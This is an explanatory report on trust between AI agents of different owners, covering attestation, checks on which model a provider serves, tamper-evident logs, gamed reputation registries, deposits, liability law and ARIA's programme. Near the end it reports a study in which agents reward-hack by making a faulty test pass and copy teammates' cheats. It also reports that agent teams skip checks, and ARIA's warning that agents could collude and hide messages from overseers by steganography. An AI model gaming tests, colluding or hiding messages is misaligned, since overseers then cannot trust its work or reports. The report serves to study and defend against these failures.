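It can be unclear whether an agent is still the same agent after part of it changes. Otsuka and colleagues separate the identity of the model (its trained weights), the agent (its standing instructions and tools), the workload (the process running on a machine) and the authority delegated to the agent. The supplier could replace the model or rewrite the instructions without changing the agent's key and certificate, and could also run 100 copies of the agent under one certificate.

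How much a change to an agent matters depends on why the agent is being identified. The supplier remains responsible for its agent whatever model it runs, but a firm that relies on tests of the agent needs to know when the agent's model or instructions have changed. To reveal such changes, ATI writes the approved model, tool list and a hash of the standing instructions into the agent's identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running, which the recipient compares with the token.

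An agent's memory is harder to identify by a hash, because it may change with every conversation and the hash would be out of date almost at once. Yet a false note in memory can change the agent's next answer as much as a new instruction would.

Existing standards do little to establish which agent acted or what software it ran. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines and judged only one, WIMSE/SPIFFE, ready for use. It identifies a running software process, but they write that it authenticates "the container and not the content". The A2A protocol lets an agent publish a signed description of its skills, but the agent's owner writes the description and no third party confirms it.

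### What ATI stops

Nguyen and Husain tested their design in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack, most of them tried 75 times across five models. The agents stopped 43% of the attacks without ATI, mainly because the models refused to cooperate, and 84% with it.

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Request from an outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
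| Secretly replaced model | 0% | 100% |
| Altered standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, and normal tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% compared with 91%). The overall figure of 84% depends on which attacks the researchers chose to include, so the individual rows are more informative. ATI reliably stops attacks that involve a false identity or a changed configuration, but it does almost nothing against prompt injection, because prompt injection doesn't change the key, the model or the standing instructions.

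All eight simulated organisations ran in a single program, and the models were small and old, such as GPT-4o-mini. More seriously, ATI relies on the machine that runs the agent to report which model is running, so a supplier that controls the machine could send a false report.

### Showing which model ran

Providers have a financial reason to lie about which model they serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found that many served a different model from the one they advertised. It identified GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model, behind one service sold as GPT-5. A customer has four main ways to check.

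| Method | What the checker needs | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Special chips and the fingerprint of the approved software | 1% to 3% of throughput | Attackers with physical access to the machine |
| Recomputation | The weights, the full prompt and the random seed | A second run of each answer checked | Rounding differences between machines |
| Cryptographic proof | A published commitment to the weights | 40 to 90 times the original computation | Usually covers a modified version of the model |
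| Statistical test | Access to the service and genuine answers for comparison | Often a few hundred requests | Errors in both directions, and providers that recognise the test |

### Hardware attestation

Attestation uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system that extends this protection from the main processor to the GPUs that run the model. In outline, a check works as follows:

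1. When the protected software starts, the processor records a fingerprint of it.
2. The firm sends a random number, so that the supplier cannot reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the number with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
4. The firm checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.

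The fingerprint covers only the software that starts, so that software must check the model file and standing instructions as it loads them. If the supplier rents its model from an AI company, that company has to provide the attestation.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured a throughput loss of about 1% to 3% in a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with unmodified software. They did not test security. In *EnclaveX* (2026), one full attestation took about 1.18 seconds. At that speed, attesting each of the firm's 200 agents once would take about four minutes, and attesting before each of the 10,000 daily actions would take more than three hours of machine time.

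Trusted execution environments are vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the hardware. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designs have increasingly sacrificed resistance to physical attack for speed. *TEE.fail* describes an attack in which a device attached to a server's memory connection extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can sign a false report for software that runs without any protection. SC Media reports that the device used cheap off-the-shelf electronics and that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that on one older generation of AMD server processors, an attacker could obtain the underlying secret with software alone.

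This is a serious problem for the pump quotation, because the supplier may own the machine that is supposed to authenticate it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the report also prove the machine belongs to a trusted organisation, such as a cloud company. The firm would then depend on that organisation to keep attackers away from its servers.

### Recomputing an answer

A second party with the same weights, prompt and random seed can run the model again and compare the outputs. *EigenAI* (2026) builds a verification service on this idea, but the service requires the outputs to match to the last bit.

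Ordinary AI services do not produce such outputs, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of additions in a model can depend on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment.

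A tiny numerical difference may change one token, and every later token depends on that token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study of 12 hardware and software configurations in which reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens. Software that fixes the order of additions removes the differences on one type of GPU, but it slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and results still differ between GPU types. *LLM-42* (2026) reduces the slowdown by making results reproducible only for selected requests, such as audits. This works if the provider is honest, but a dishonest provider could use the selection to learn which answers someone might check.

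A checker can catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model by recomputing a small random sample of answers, because the provider has to substitute often to save much money. If the provider substitutes 100 of the firm's 10,000 daily answers and the checker recomputes a random 5% of the 10,000, the chance of finding at least one substitution is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The firm usually cannot do this for a closed model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that customers of such a model never have its weights, the complete prompt and the seed. The developer would have to give them to an auditor both sides trust.

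### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a checker verify a model's answer without having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without containing them. The provider then proves that a particular answer follows from the prompt and those weights.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a provider multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and reports the result C. Repeating the calculation takes about n³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

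A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 3n² multiplications, or three million instead of a billion when n is 1,000. If all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p. With the prime used in Sable, a recent proof system, that bound is about one in two billion. Sable extends these random checks to every layer of a model, and its checker needs only the commitment to the weights.

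In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generated a proof for a 4,096-token run of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it is much faster than with zkLLM, an earlier system that needed up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. If each of the firm's 10,000 daily actions required one such proof, the proofs would cost $640 a day and occupy about 11 GPUs around the clock. Human review at $1 per action would cost $10,000 a day, but a reviewer can also judge the action itself, which a proof of the computation does not cover.

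Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model completely. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Anthropic's FlashProve makes such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens a second on one GPU.

Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In one test, Sable's version and the original ranked the same next token highest at 86.3% of positions. A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version, or its proof will describe a different computation from the one that produced the customer's output. Song instead checks samples of the original computation and allows small rounding differences. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response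 and still pass the check.

A proof may also concern the wrong model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that many zero-knowledge proofs show only that some private weights produced the answer. A dishonest provider could choose weights that require hardly any computation. The firm therefore needs separate evidence that the committed weights belong to a model someone has tested.

Faster proofs check only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals selected paths through the network. A full zkLLM proof for the same model took 388 seconds. The faster method can miss a deviation outside the selected paths.

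### Statistical tests of a service

If a provider does not cooperate, a customer can still compare its answers with genuine answers from the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) sends 200 requests, for less than 16 cents, and looks for individual answers that the advertised model is unlikely to write. When a provider diverted 10% of requests to another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates how much of the traffic a provider diverts.

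Many tests assume that an honest provider always uses the same settings. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that, for coding agents, this assumption led three of six earlier methods, including the one from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, to wrongly flag every honest service that had switched off the model's reasoning.

CertClaim starts with a list of every setting the provider may use. The auditor runs coding tasks on the genuine model under each setting, then gives similar tasks to the service. For each permitted setting g, the test combines the evidence, such as the agent's working habits and its answers to special questions, into a p-value, p_g. p_g is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the service were honest and used that setting. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if the largest p_g is at most 5%, which means no single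 permitted setting explains all the evidence.

Lu and colleagues tested this on eight advertised models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 combinations of model, software and tasks. CertClaim detected 97% of substitutes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its rate of false accusations was consistent with the intended 5% limit in all 18 combinations, while no earlier method achieved this in more than 12. When a provider sent a quarter of its traffic to a substitute, detection ranged from 71% to 100% with one batch of tasks and from 87% to 100% with four batches.

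When cheating is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make a large share of accusations wrong. If a firm audits 100 providers and one of them cheats, it would on average catch 0.97 cheats and accuse 0.99 honest providers, so about half of its accusations would be wrong. Repeating the audit would clear a provider that was flagged by chance, but not one that honestly uses a setting missing from the list.

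CertClaim has difficulty detecting models made by blending the advertised model with a close relative. A provider can also try to recognise the audit's questions and have the genuine model answer them. When the genuine model answered half of these questions, the detection rate for a compressed version of one model fell to 15%. Lu and colleagues also found that, after seeing ten examples, software could identify almost all audits built from artificial tasks but only about 1% of those built from real software issues. Auditors should therefore use tasks that resemble the customer's normal work.

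### Tamper-evident logs

To establish what an agent did, the firm needs a record that nobody can quietly edit after a dispute. Nguyen and Husain use a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

hᵢ = H(entry i, hᵢ₋₁)

The organisation signs every entry. If someone later changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. In a short test, the check found every altered field and forged signature. It missed entries deleted from the end of the chain, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Anyone with the organisation's signing key could also rewrite the entire chain.

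An outside copy of the latest hash prevents both, at least for entries made before the copy. In the system Kroehl describes, both parties sign a record of each interaction, and the operator publishes hashes of the records on a public blockchain. The supplier then cannot remove the pump quotation from its records without contradicting the firm's copy.

After an incident, investigators can use the log to establish which agent acted, under whose authority and in what order. If the cause was a faulty model update, they can find every other action taken by that version and revoke the agents' credentials. But the log covers only actions that pass through the logging software. ATI's log also leaves out the model's reasoning and any record of who delegated the work, so an investigator may learn that an agent sent a wrong price without learning why.

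A more complete log would help investigators answer more questions, but it would also hold more confidential data, such as customers' names and negotiated prices. ATI stores hashes of these details instead of the text. An investigator who obtains the original text elsewhere can check that it matches the hash. However, a hash does little to hide a detail that can be guessed. To uncover a price below $100,000, an attacker could hash all ten million possible amounts, to the cent, and find the match within seconds.

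Kroehl's system makes each hash depend on a secret key as well. If a customer asks the company to erase their data, it can destroy both the data and the key, and the hash that remains on the blockchain reveals nothing useful. Even so, the log may show who deals with whom and how often. Otsuka and colleagues see a basic conflict between letting investigators connect events across agents and over time and preventing others from doing the same, as privacy requires. They know of no framework that achieves both.

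### A verified agent with a wrong quotation

The supplier's agent offers the 500 pumps for $40,000. Its certificate is valid, the attestation matches the approved model and instructions, and the log shows that the agent read the supplier's price list and quoted $80 per pump. These records are accurate, but the price list is last year's. The current price is $104 per pump, or $52,000 in total. A cryptographic proof would only confirm that the model had calculated its answer correctly from the old list.

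The agent could pass the same checks even if the supplier meant to deceive. Its approved instructions might tell it to quote a low price and add charges after the order. Attestation would confirm that the agent had received those instructions, but the firm could not read them if it had only their hash.

To detect the wrong price, the firm has to compare the quotation with another source, such as the supplier's current catalogue or the firm's own recent orders. It could also ask a person at the supplier to confirm the price before turning down other offers. If the supplier later demands $52,000, the signed message and the log prove that the supplier's agent offered the pumps for $40,000 and show which price list the agent used. Whether the supplier must honour that offer depends on the contract and the law.

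## Reputation, deposits and liability between owners

The firm can prove that the supplier's agent offered 500 pumps for $40,000, but not that the pumps will arrive. It can't run its own reliability tests on the supplier's agent, limit that agent's permissions or switch it off, and the supplier has no more control over the firm's purchasing agent. Each can still check the other's past behavior, ask for a deposit that the other would lose by cheating, and seek compensation in court.

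Economists explain why firms exist partly by comparing the cost of doing work in-house with the cost of negotiating with outsiders and monitoring them. Tomašev and colleagues apply this comparison to agents. An agent can do a task itself, give it to a subagent whose abilities it knows fully, choose an outside agent with an established record, or try one it has never dealt with. The unfamiliar agent may charge the least, but its price doesn't include the risk of using it. Suppose a new supplier offers a firm pumps for $40,000, a supplier the firm has used for years charges $44,000 for the same pumps, and both want payment in advance. If the new supplier kept the money and delivered nothing, the firm would lose $40,000 and still have to spend $44,000. The new supplier is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of this is below about 9%.

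### Estimating reliability from past jobs

A simple way to estimate an agent's chance of success, from a record of s successes in n trials, is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

A formula that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace scores an agent's reliability after adding one success and one failure to its record. An agent that succeeded in 98 of 100 jobs therefore scores 99/102, or 97.1%. The adjustment barely changes a long record, but it keeps a single lucky job from counting as perfect reliability.

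| Record | Share of successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs | None | 50% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 98 of 100 | 98% | 97.1% |
| 9,800 of 10,000 | 98% | 98.0% |

The formula assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the first job, and that the jobs are independent and equally difficult. On those assumptions, an agent with 98 successes in 100 jobs has a 95% chance of a true success rate between about 93% and 99%. If the pump supplier had this record, its estimated chance of failure would be 2.9%, which is under the 9% limit, so the firm would take the offer.

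A dishonest owner can get round the estimate quite easily, for example by inventing customers. If the owner sets up 100 false buyers and has 98 of them report a success, the agent's record looks the same as an honest one. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many.

Owners can also discard a bad record. An agent with 20 successes in 60 jobs scores 34%, but returns to 50% if its owner registers it under a new name. A firm could remove this incentive by giving newcomers a lower starting score, such as the 10% they would get under (s + 1)/(n + 10). But an honest newcomer would then need 80 successes in a row, instead of eight, to reach 90%.

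The formula also gives a $20 order the same weight as a $40,000 one. An owner could succeed on 98 of 100 small orders, worth $2,000 in total, and then keep the $40,000 for the pumps. The score would fall only from 97.1% to 96.1%. Weighting each job by its value would make the fraud far more visible, but only after the firm had lost its money.

An agent's track record is attached to its name, and the owner may since have switched the agent to a cheaper model or sold the name to someone else. Attestation can reveal that the model has changed, but a firm considering the agent then has no record for the new model.

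### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. It began operating in January 2026. One registry identifies each agent with a token. The agent's owner can sell the token and edit the description it points to. A second registry holds ratings, which anyone can submit except the agent's owner and the operators the owner has authorised. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, had not entered service on the main networks by mid-May.

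Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the identity and rating registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. To find suspect ratings, they traced where reviewers got the blockchain's own currency, which is needed to pay transaction fees. They looked up who first sent currency to each reviewer's account, who first funded that sender, and so on back to the original source. If several reviewers shared a source, the researchers treated the group as suspect, removed its ratings and recalculated each agent's score.

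| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Suspect reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

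Across the three blockchains, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents, or 82%, had no ratings left after the suspect ratings were removed. Among the agents that still had some, the suspect ratings had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by a median of nine on BNB Smart Chain.

A shared source of funds does not prove that reviewers are fake. A company might set up accounts for many real customers, and strangers might buy their first currency from the same exchange. The test can also miss an attacker who funds each account separately. Innocent explanations are less likely for the largest groups, though, because their members worked through long lists of agents and gave the same few scores with the same labels. That looks more like the work of software than of customers.

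Even without the funding test, the ratings were weak evidence. Between 98.7% and 100% of them came with no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made at least one payment of the kind the researchers looked for during the study. The ratings were also hard to compare because some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100 under the same label, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars.

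These numbers are also easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the average to any target τ. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000, which the registry would accept, would reduce its average to zero. A cap of 100 on each rating would stop this, but scores based on few ratings would still be cheap to change. To raise an agent with 20 ratings from an average of 80 to 90, its owner would need 20 ratings of 100, which would cost about five cents at the median cost of $0.0027 per rating on Base.

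The ERC-8004 specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks and leaves the filtering to other services. Its designers never presented the simple average as a measure of trust. Xiong and colleagues reply that the reviewer-reputation systems this filtering depends on do not yet exist. Among the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received only $0.70. They did not measure whether any buyer lost money because of a false rating, and reviewers might behave differently in a market where more money was at stake.

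### Repairing the ratings

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each kind of rating have a fixed unit and range, and that the registry replace its simple average with a median or trimmed average. They would also limit each reviewer's contribution, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median resists a few extreme values, but an attacker who supplies more than half of the ratings controls it. Suspect reviewers supplied 96.3% of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and 92.6% on Base, so a median would not have helped much there.

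They also want every rating to be tied to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment or a confirmed task. This would make false ratings more expensive, but an owner could pay its own agent from a second account and get the money back, so the evidence would need to come from someone with no stake in the score. Their other proposals would cap the influence of all accounts that share a source of funds and make influence cost more as the value at stake rises. They have not built or tested any of these proposals.

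*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task and giving more weight to successes that were checked thoroughly. In its example, agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Agent β has completed only 50, but it has done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, according to expert reviewers. A buyer needs an audit of software that controls $10 million. A single overall score would favour α. Under the proposal, the buyer ignores both agents' debugging records and chooses β, even if α has also done ten audits that passed an automated scan.

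Narrower records make the score more relevant but leave less evidence to calculate it from. Suppose the firm counts only the pump supplier's deliveries of equipment worth more than $10,000, and finds eight, all successful. The estimated chance of success is then 9/10. That leaves a 10% chance of failure, just above the firm's limit, so it should order from the $44,000 supplier after all.

*AgentReputation* is also an untested design, and Chishti and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. There is no agreed way to measure how thorough a check was. Agents may learn to pass a familiar check without being good at the work, and a reviewer may collude with an agent to approve bad work.

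### Deposits and escrow

The firm can rely less on the supplier's record if it pays through escrow, where a third party holds the $40,000 and releases it when the pumps arrive. The supplier then gains nothing by failing to send them. Escrow does not prevent cheating that is harder to notice, such as fitting inferior seals that will fail in two years.

For hidden cheating, the firm can ask for a deposit that the supplier forfeits if caught. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, D the deposit and q the chance of detection. A cheating supplier can expect to gain (1 − q)G and lose qD, so cheating does not pay if:

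qD > (1 − q)G

The deposit must therefore be greater than G(1 − q)/q. If the inferior seals save the supplier $5,000, the minimum deposits are:

| Chance of detection | Deposit as a multiple of the gain | Deposit for a $5,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $5,000 |
| 25% | 3 | $15,000 |
| 10% | 9 | $45,000 |
| 1% | 99 | $495,000 |

If a supplier has a 10% chance of being caught and must give back what it saved when caught, the deposit must be more than nine times the gain. If it can keep the $5,000 either way, the deposit must be more than ten times the gain, or $50,000.

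Whoever holds a supplier's deposit has to reserve a separate amount for each order, as with a shared spending limit. Otherwise, the supplier could profit by cheating on several orders at once. If it put up $45,000 for ten orders together and cheated on all of them, with a 90% chance of gaining $5,000 on each, it could expect to gain $45,000. The chance that at least one buyer would notice is 65%, so its expected loss would be only about $29,000.

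Large deposits also burden honest suppliers. A supplier with 20 open orders and a $45,000 deposit on each would have to lock up $900,000, which a large manufacturer might manage but a small workshop could not. If inspectors wrongly reported cheating in 1% of honest orders, the supplier would also lose an average of $450 per order.

Chishti and colleagues suggest asking newcomers for larger deposits than established agents, because a newcomer has no reputation to lose. This discourages agents from abandoning a bad name, but it is hardest on honest newcomers with little money. They also consider giving newcomers low-risk tasks in a sandbox or asking them to complete demonstration tasks, and leave the right balance to later research. Better inspection would help all honest parties. If it raised the chance of detecting cheating from 10% to 50%, the deposit for the pumps could fall from $45,000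 to $5,000.

### Who judges a dispute

On a blockchain, a program called a smart contract can hold the deposit and pay it out automatically. It can confirm that a payment arrived or a deadline passed, because the blockchain records both, but it cannot inspect a seal. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that a blockchain cannot determine whether a model's reasoning is correct or whether the information an agent retrieved is true. Someone outside the system has to report such facts, and the smart contract will act on the report even if it is false.

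The firm should not be the one to judge whether the seals are inferior. If it received the whole $45,000 deposit whenever it reported inferior seals, it would gain more from a false report than the supplier could gain by cheating. Limiting the firm's share to its actual loss would remove much of this temptation, but the firm might still exaggerate the loss.

An independent inspector has less reason to favour either side, but may take a bribe. A supplier about to lose $45,000 could pay the inspector $20,000 and still save $25,000. Chishti and colleagues recommend choosing inspectors at random and having a second one check important cases by a different method. They would also track each inspector's accuracy over time, because honest inspectors may disagree. A language model would be a cheaper judge, but Goel and colleagues found that such judges are biased.

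Hiring a person to judge disputes costs too much for very small purchases. The median agent on Base, for example, had received only $0.70. Buyers can instead keep each purchase small, accept occasional losses, and stop buying from agents that disappoint them.

### Who is liable in law

An injured party can also go to court, but it needs a person or company to sue. Lawmakers and lawyers in England, California and the European Union have taken different approaches to this, but none lets a business avoid responsibility simply by blaming its AI.

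*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Matthew Lavy, Richard Munden and colleagues for the industry-led UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, sets out how existing English law applies to unintended harm. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting, summarises the final version, published in July 2026, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* If the parties have a contract, it will usually determine who pays. Otherwise, the main route is negligence, where the victim must show that someone owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused foreseeable harm. A careless user of AI is likely to be liable, and so is the developer of an application for a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most cases unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

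In English law, an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrongdoing, which means it can be liable without being at fault itself. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. If a supplier has tested and monitored its agent carefully and the agent still harms a stranger, the stranger may therefore find it harder to win a negligence claim than if an employee had made the same mistake. The taskforce does expect greater autonomy to shift some liability to developers. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does without that input.

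Consumers in the UK have firmer protection. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for an agent's conduct as for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. The authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers. The authority expects someone with suitable experience to review an agent's dealings with customers regularly. Random audits might meet this expectation, though the guidance does not specify how much a firm has to check.

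The California Legislature added a section to the Civil Code that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026. In a letter supporting the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) argued that injured people would otherwise have no recourse. A claimant still has to prove the other elements of liability, and the rule does not specify how a court would divide the blame between the company that built an agent and the one that used it.

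The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Under its new directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault, and the text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2024) covers software. A victim still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume either one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Courts can also order companies to present evidence in an understandable form, which could include the records of what an agent did. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law.

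Much of this would not help the firm with its pump order. The British guidance protects consumers, and the directive covers damage to natural persons, not companies, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. English law may allow a claim if the firm turned down other offers because of the wrong price, since a company that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf will generally be liable for the chatbot's negligent misstatements. But the taskforce left out how AI systems form contracts, so its statement does not settle whether the supplier must sell the pumps for $40,000. The two companies would do better to agree in advance which binding offers their agents can make, up to what amount, and what happens if a price is obviously wrong.

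### Insurance

Winning in court is worth little if the supplier has no money. Liability insurance can pay instead, and an insurer could also guarantee a small supplier's deposit for a fee, so the supplier would not have to lock up the full $45,000. In either case, the insurer needs to estimate how likely the agent is to cause a loss, and it has a financial reason to ask for good evidence.

Companies cannot assume that their existing insurance policies cover agents. Reed Smith advises them to compare the new European rules with their product liability, cyber, and technology errors and omissions insurance, the last of which covers claims that a technology product or service failed to work as it should. The firm singles out exclusions, the countries a policy covers, and contractual promises to bear another company's losses.

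Agents are also harder to insure because many share the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. It can expect ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely have more than 20. If the losses instead come from a flaw in a model all the companies use, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but an insurer that collected only that much in premiums could not pay the claims. It would have to hold much more capital, limit how many customers depend on the same model, or exclude such losses from the policy.

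### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, wants agents to do much of the work of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA's plan for a programme of nearly £50 million, starts from the cost of this work. If agents made it much cheaper, people could strike deals that are now too small to be worth the effort. For example, a delivery van's agent might pay residents' agents a few pence for permission to drive down their street, instead of the council banning all vehicles.

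An agent in ARIA's design has four jobs. For the pump order, the firm's purchasing agent would first turn the staff's loose instructions into precise rules, such as a top price of $45,000 and a ban on revealing when the firm needs the pumps. It would then negotiate with the supplier's agent, choose or design a secure procedure for carrying out the deal, and give the firm a report it could verify. ARIA is funding free, open-source tools for these jobs and research into what such systems can guarantee.

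One early project has produced agents that negotiate a contract and then enforce it by writing it as a smart contract. Marro, in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, describes this as a system that neither side can undermine, and hopes to extend it from two agents to hundreds. Such a contract would remove the risk that a party refuses to pay, but someone would still have to judge whether the pumps are any good.

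ARIA plans to test the tools in the Arena, a physical site in the UK where agents will run small organisations that trade with each other, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and ARIA will reward others for finding weaknesses. It plans to score agents on whether they complete their tasks and whether they follow their security rules, such as not leaking data. ARIA first hoped to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects it to open in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

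The programme deliberately treats coordination as separate from alignment. ARIA believes it can make progress on secure dealings between agents even if the agents are "stupid" and "misaligned". This is reasonable for the supplier's agent, since escrow and signed records protect the firm whatever that agent is trying to do, but it is less convincing for the firm's own agent. If the purchasing agent misunderstands its instructions and orders 5,000 pumps, a contract that nobody can undermine will hold the firm to the order. The first of the four jobs, working out what the user wants, is part of the alignment problem, and ARIA lists loss of control through badly specified goals among its open questions.

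ARIA also acknowledges that early versions of the agents could leak private information, and that making more of the physical world readable by agents could open new routes for surveillance. It adds that inequality could grow if only some people can afford capable agents. Some safety researchers think highly capable AI should only give advice and never act. ARIA replies that agents are coming anyway and need secure foundations, though it accepts that the disagreement deserves more study. It plans an independent board to rule on changes to the challenges, and would ban uses that could lead to surveillance.

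It also warns that agents skilled in cryptography could collude against people. It lists steganography, hiding one message inside another so that an overseer does not notice, as a useful ability for agents. The planned scores might not reveal such collusion. If two suppliers' agents secretly agreed to charge $60,000 for the pumps, each could complete its task, protect its owner's data and earn full marks, while the firm overpaid by $20,000.

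## How agents affect one another's conduct

Agents can also make one another's conduct worse without colluding. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but followed ethical standards less closely. An agent in a team may do something its instructions forbid, or skip a check that it would have made alone. This differs from the spread of honest errors, such as when one agent copies a wrong account number from another.

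### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how agents affect one another's conduct, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance. The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. Researchers call earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading "reward hacking".

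Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams of four or 16, the agents shared a record of the code their teammates had submitted, which labeled any code that passed the visible tests "accepted". A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

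Once a teammate's accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats and varied their number:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

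The 94% figure is for GPT-5.6 Luna and does not apply to agents in general. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. That is far below 94% but well above the 7% for agents working alone. An accepted cheat seems to suggest that cheating is permitted and to show a method that works where every honest program fails. After a rejection, cheating no longer looks permitted, but other agents can still see the method.

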